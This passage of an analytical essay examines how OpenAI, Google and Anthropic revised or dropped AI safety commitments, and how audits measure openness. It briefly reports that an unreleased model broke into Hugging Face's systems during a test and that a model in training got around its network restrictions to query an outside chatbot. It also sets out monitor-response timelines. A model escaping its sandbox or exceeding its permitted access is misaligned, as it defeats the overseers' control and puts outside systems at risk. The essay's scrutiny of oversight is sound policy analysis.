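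The DARPA example is a fair criticism of the old rule, which was broad enough to forbid defensive work that few people would object to. But OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. DARPA had announced the collaboration in August 2023, so the company's conduct had been inconsistent with its policy for about five months.

### Google's four pledges

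Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested Project Maven. The principles listed four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms," technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Google removed the whole list on February 4, 2025.

Bloomberg reported the deletion in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) after comparing the page with screenshots. The list was still online on January 30, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). When Bloomberg asked about the deletion, Google pointed to a blog post it had published the same day. The post, by two senior executives, did not highlight the removal (Bicheno, 2025).

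The post did give a general reason, describing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and calling on democracies to build AI that "supports national security," according to a copy of The Verge's report at thevergenews.pages.dev. Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in its new principles. The digital rights group EFF wrote that all four of the old principles were gone. The prohibitions are gone, but Google still mentions international law and human rights as standards its oversight should meet.

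Google's statements are evidence that competition and national security influenced the decision, but not that a government requested it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing alone doesn't show government influence, because Google could have been planning the change for a year. Google's classified contract with the Pentagon, reported 14 months later, is an example of work the change made easier, but it isn't evidence of Google's motive.

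Demis Hassabis, one of the two executives, had said in 2015 that the terms on which Google bought his company, DeepMind, kept its technology out of military use. The blog post did not explain what had happened to those terms, which makes the silence about existing systems more troubling.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and used to describe it as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped those words. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that the new version also turned protection against theft of a model by a hostile state into a recommendation to the whole industry, and removed radiological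 and nuclear risks without explanation.

Anthropic announced this change itself. Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes Time's report. Williams and Freund confirmed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection.

Anthropic replaced some of its promises with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It gave three connected reasons for the change (Anthropic, 2026). Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for caution. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no single company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone; a RAND report had found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible."

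Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported.

The evidence of government pressure is much weaker. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day Anthropic released the new policy, and a CNN report carried by CP24 (2026) discussed the two events together. Anthropic said the update had always been planned and had nothing to do with the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic Abandons Core Safety Pledge as Pentagon Ultimatum Looms* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish. The blog is not a strong source and was skeptical of the denial. But the Department's known demands concerned use restrictions, not pauses in training. Anthropic also published a roadmap of safety goals and a first risk report with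 the policy, and it could hardly have written all three that day.

On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult." If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, and made the documented case a recommendation rather than a requirement. The timing shows why a developer should explain each change of threshold separately, particularly when a current model is close, though it doesn't show that Anthropic raised the threshold because a model was about to reach it.

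Anthropic keeps a better record of its smaller changes. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) offers marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0, the largest revision. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a table of the promises it dropped would be readable. For version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision, eight days before it first had to meet the standard. Readers could dispute that description because the marked-up copy showed exactly which words had changed.

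Publishing the text also improved it. Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pointed out that "double the rate of progress" could refer either to AI's abilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic settled the question within six weeks. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so its November finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold should be judged by the May definition. By July 8, the policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

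### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It said the main reasons were that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that most of the framework dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

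No replacement text appears to be public, so nobody can yet tell which words were removed. The sentence to watch in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level while it is still in development, "irrespective of deployment plans." If OpenAI drops that sentence, it could again leave its most dangerous models lightly guarded until just before release. The 2025 revision had already removed mass manipulation from the risks the framework covers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

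OpenAI has rightly kept applying the old rules in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said in August it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. At the end of September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices."

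OpenAI has promised to involve outside organizations in its work on safeguards, but it has set no public date for a draft, and it is unclear who is writing one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. According to the article, OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety. Under the existing rules, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. The new framework will presumably go through the same people.

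There is no public evidence that a government demanded this rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had to prepare for similar models elsewhere, but he was explaining the need for stronger safeguards. The changes OpenAI has made so far mostly tighten its safeguards and are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

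A company can also weaken a commitment without editing the published text. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Vague standards make this easier. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, so the company could accept weaker evidence next year and still claim to follow the same text.

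Outsiders can at least keep their own copies of what companies publish. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded on August 19 that OpenAI had reorganized its safety page to feature the August announcement in place of the 2025 framework, although the framework was still in force. Automatic tracking like this would probably have caught the OpenAI and Google deletions within a day.

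### What audits of openness measure

Researchers have tried to score developers on openness and on whether they keep their word. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index based on experts' grades. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the quality of safety frameworks.

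| Audit | Design | Sample | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 100 indicators covering data, computing power, the model, its use and its effects | 13 companies | Average about 40 out of 100; IBM 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, xAI 14 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Independent experts grade 35 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey | 8 companies | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, the rest in the D range |
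| White House commitments, August 2025 | Public evidence on eight commitments | 16 companies | OpenAI highest at 83%; average a little over 50% |
| SaferAI's ratings, 2025 | 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries | 12 frameworks | 8% to 35% |

The average on the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers added harder indicators and several secretive companies. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions. The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score does not show that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

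The White House study has a similar limit, because the researchers could only score what companies had made public. On protecting models from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe, which is understandable, since a detailed description could help a thief.

SaferAI judged companies' written frameworks, not whether they followed them. Evidence about that comes mostly from the developers themselves. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on commitments it had made at two international summits and said it "remains committed" to them. Anthropic's review of the first year under its own policy was more useful because the company admitted specific failures. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed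 to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and then loosened some of the rules, for example by allowing six months between tests instead of three.

Outsiders can check a developer's conduct more easily when it publishes a number. In August 2026 OpenAI said that if its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On September 20 a model in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI published both the standard and the timeline, so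 the public can see that it missed the standard by about two hours, unless the alert had a lower priority.

Disputes over a published line are harder to settle when its wording is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

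None of these audits can cover a classified contract. A company earns credit for publishing its usage policy even if that policy doesn't bind its largest government customer. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic agreed, in private talks, to give up most of its restrictions on the Department of War. Of the changes discussed here, this one has the clearest evidence of government demand, and no public changelog recorded it. Index publishers could partly fix this by asking companies whether any customer has looser terms than the public policy. A company could answer yes or no without revealing the customer, and Anthropic already says publicly that it may tailor its rules for governments.

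**Withdrawn promises.** A company can also score better in compliance studies by promising less. Suppose a developer makes ten promises and keeps eight, for a score of 80%. If it deletes the two it broke, it scores 100% the next year without changing its behavior. Auditors should therefore count the promises withdrawn since the last audit and list them separately. All four audits predate the 2026 revisions, so their scores don't reflect Anthropic's decision to drop its pause.

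### Whether a promise that can change is worth making

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its commitments, and that some decided no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a trend of companies weakening their commitments as their profit incentives grew. It argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release models they judged highly dangerous.

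The critics have a strong argument. A promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and a developer that can drop it at that point was never really bound by it. Anthropic's pledge closely fits this description. Anthropic put its existing safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, then dropped the pledge before the much more expensive ones were due. A footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund observe that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

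However, a developer that could never revise a promise would make very few, and would end up with promises that were false or harmful. OpenAI's ban on military uses had become misleading by the time it was working with DARPA, and Anthropic could not have kept a promise of security that RAND considers impossible. Williams and Freund add that a strict pause gives a company a reason not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold. They thought it "better to be honest about constraints" than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow in practice.

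Revisable promises have also changed companies' behavior while the promises were in force. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters to block help with biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under a rule that it was free to rewrite. Companies might have taken some of these steps anyway, and most of the evidence comes from them, but the promises very likely had some effect.

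Anthropic's conduct in one week of February 2026 counts against both extreme views. On Tuesday it dropped its promise to pause development. On Thursday it refused to drop two use restrictions, although the government was threatening to blacklist it. The company was equally free to change either promise, but it could keep the use restrictions whatever its rivals did. It believed that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. A promise that a developer can keep on its own is likely to last longer than one that makes sense only if competitors do the same, so readers should trust it more.

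The argument for flexibility also doesn't justify changing a promise overnight. Williams and Freund compare pausing, using the escape clause, and dropping the pledge openly. Anthropic could also have announced in advance that it meant to drop the pledge and kept the old rules for models it had already trained. The threshold Claude Opus 4.6 was approaching would then still have applied to it. A developer could make this a standing rule, so that stricter limits take effect at once, while looser ones take effect only after 90 days and apply only to new models.

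Such a delay would set back a company that wanted to withdraw a promise to pause. Models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so a company that waited 90 days could fall most of a doubling behind its rivals. Waiting to lift a use restriction would usually do little harm. Google could have announced in November 2024 that it planned to remove its pledges on weapons and surveillance, and its employees could have argued about the decision before it was final.
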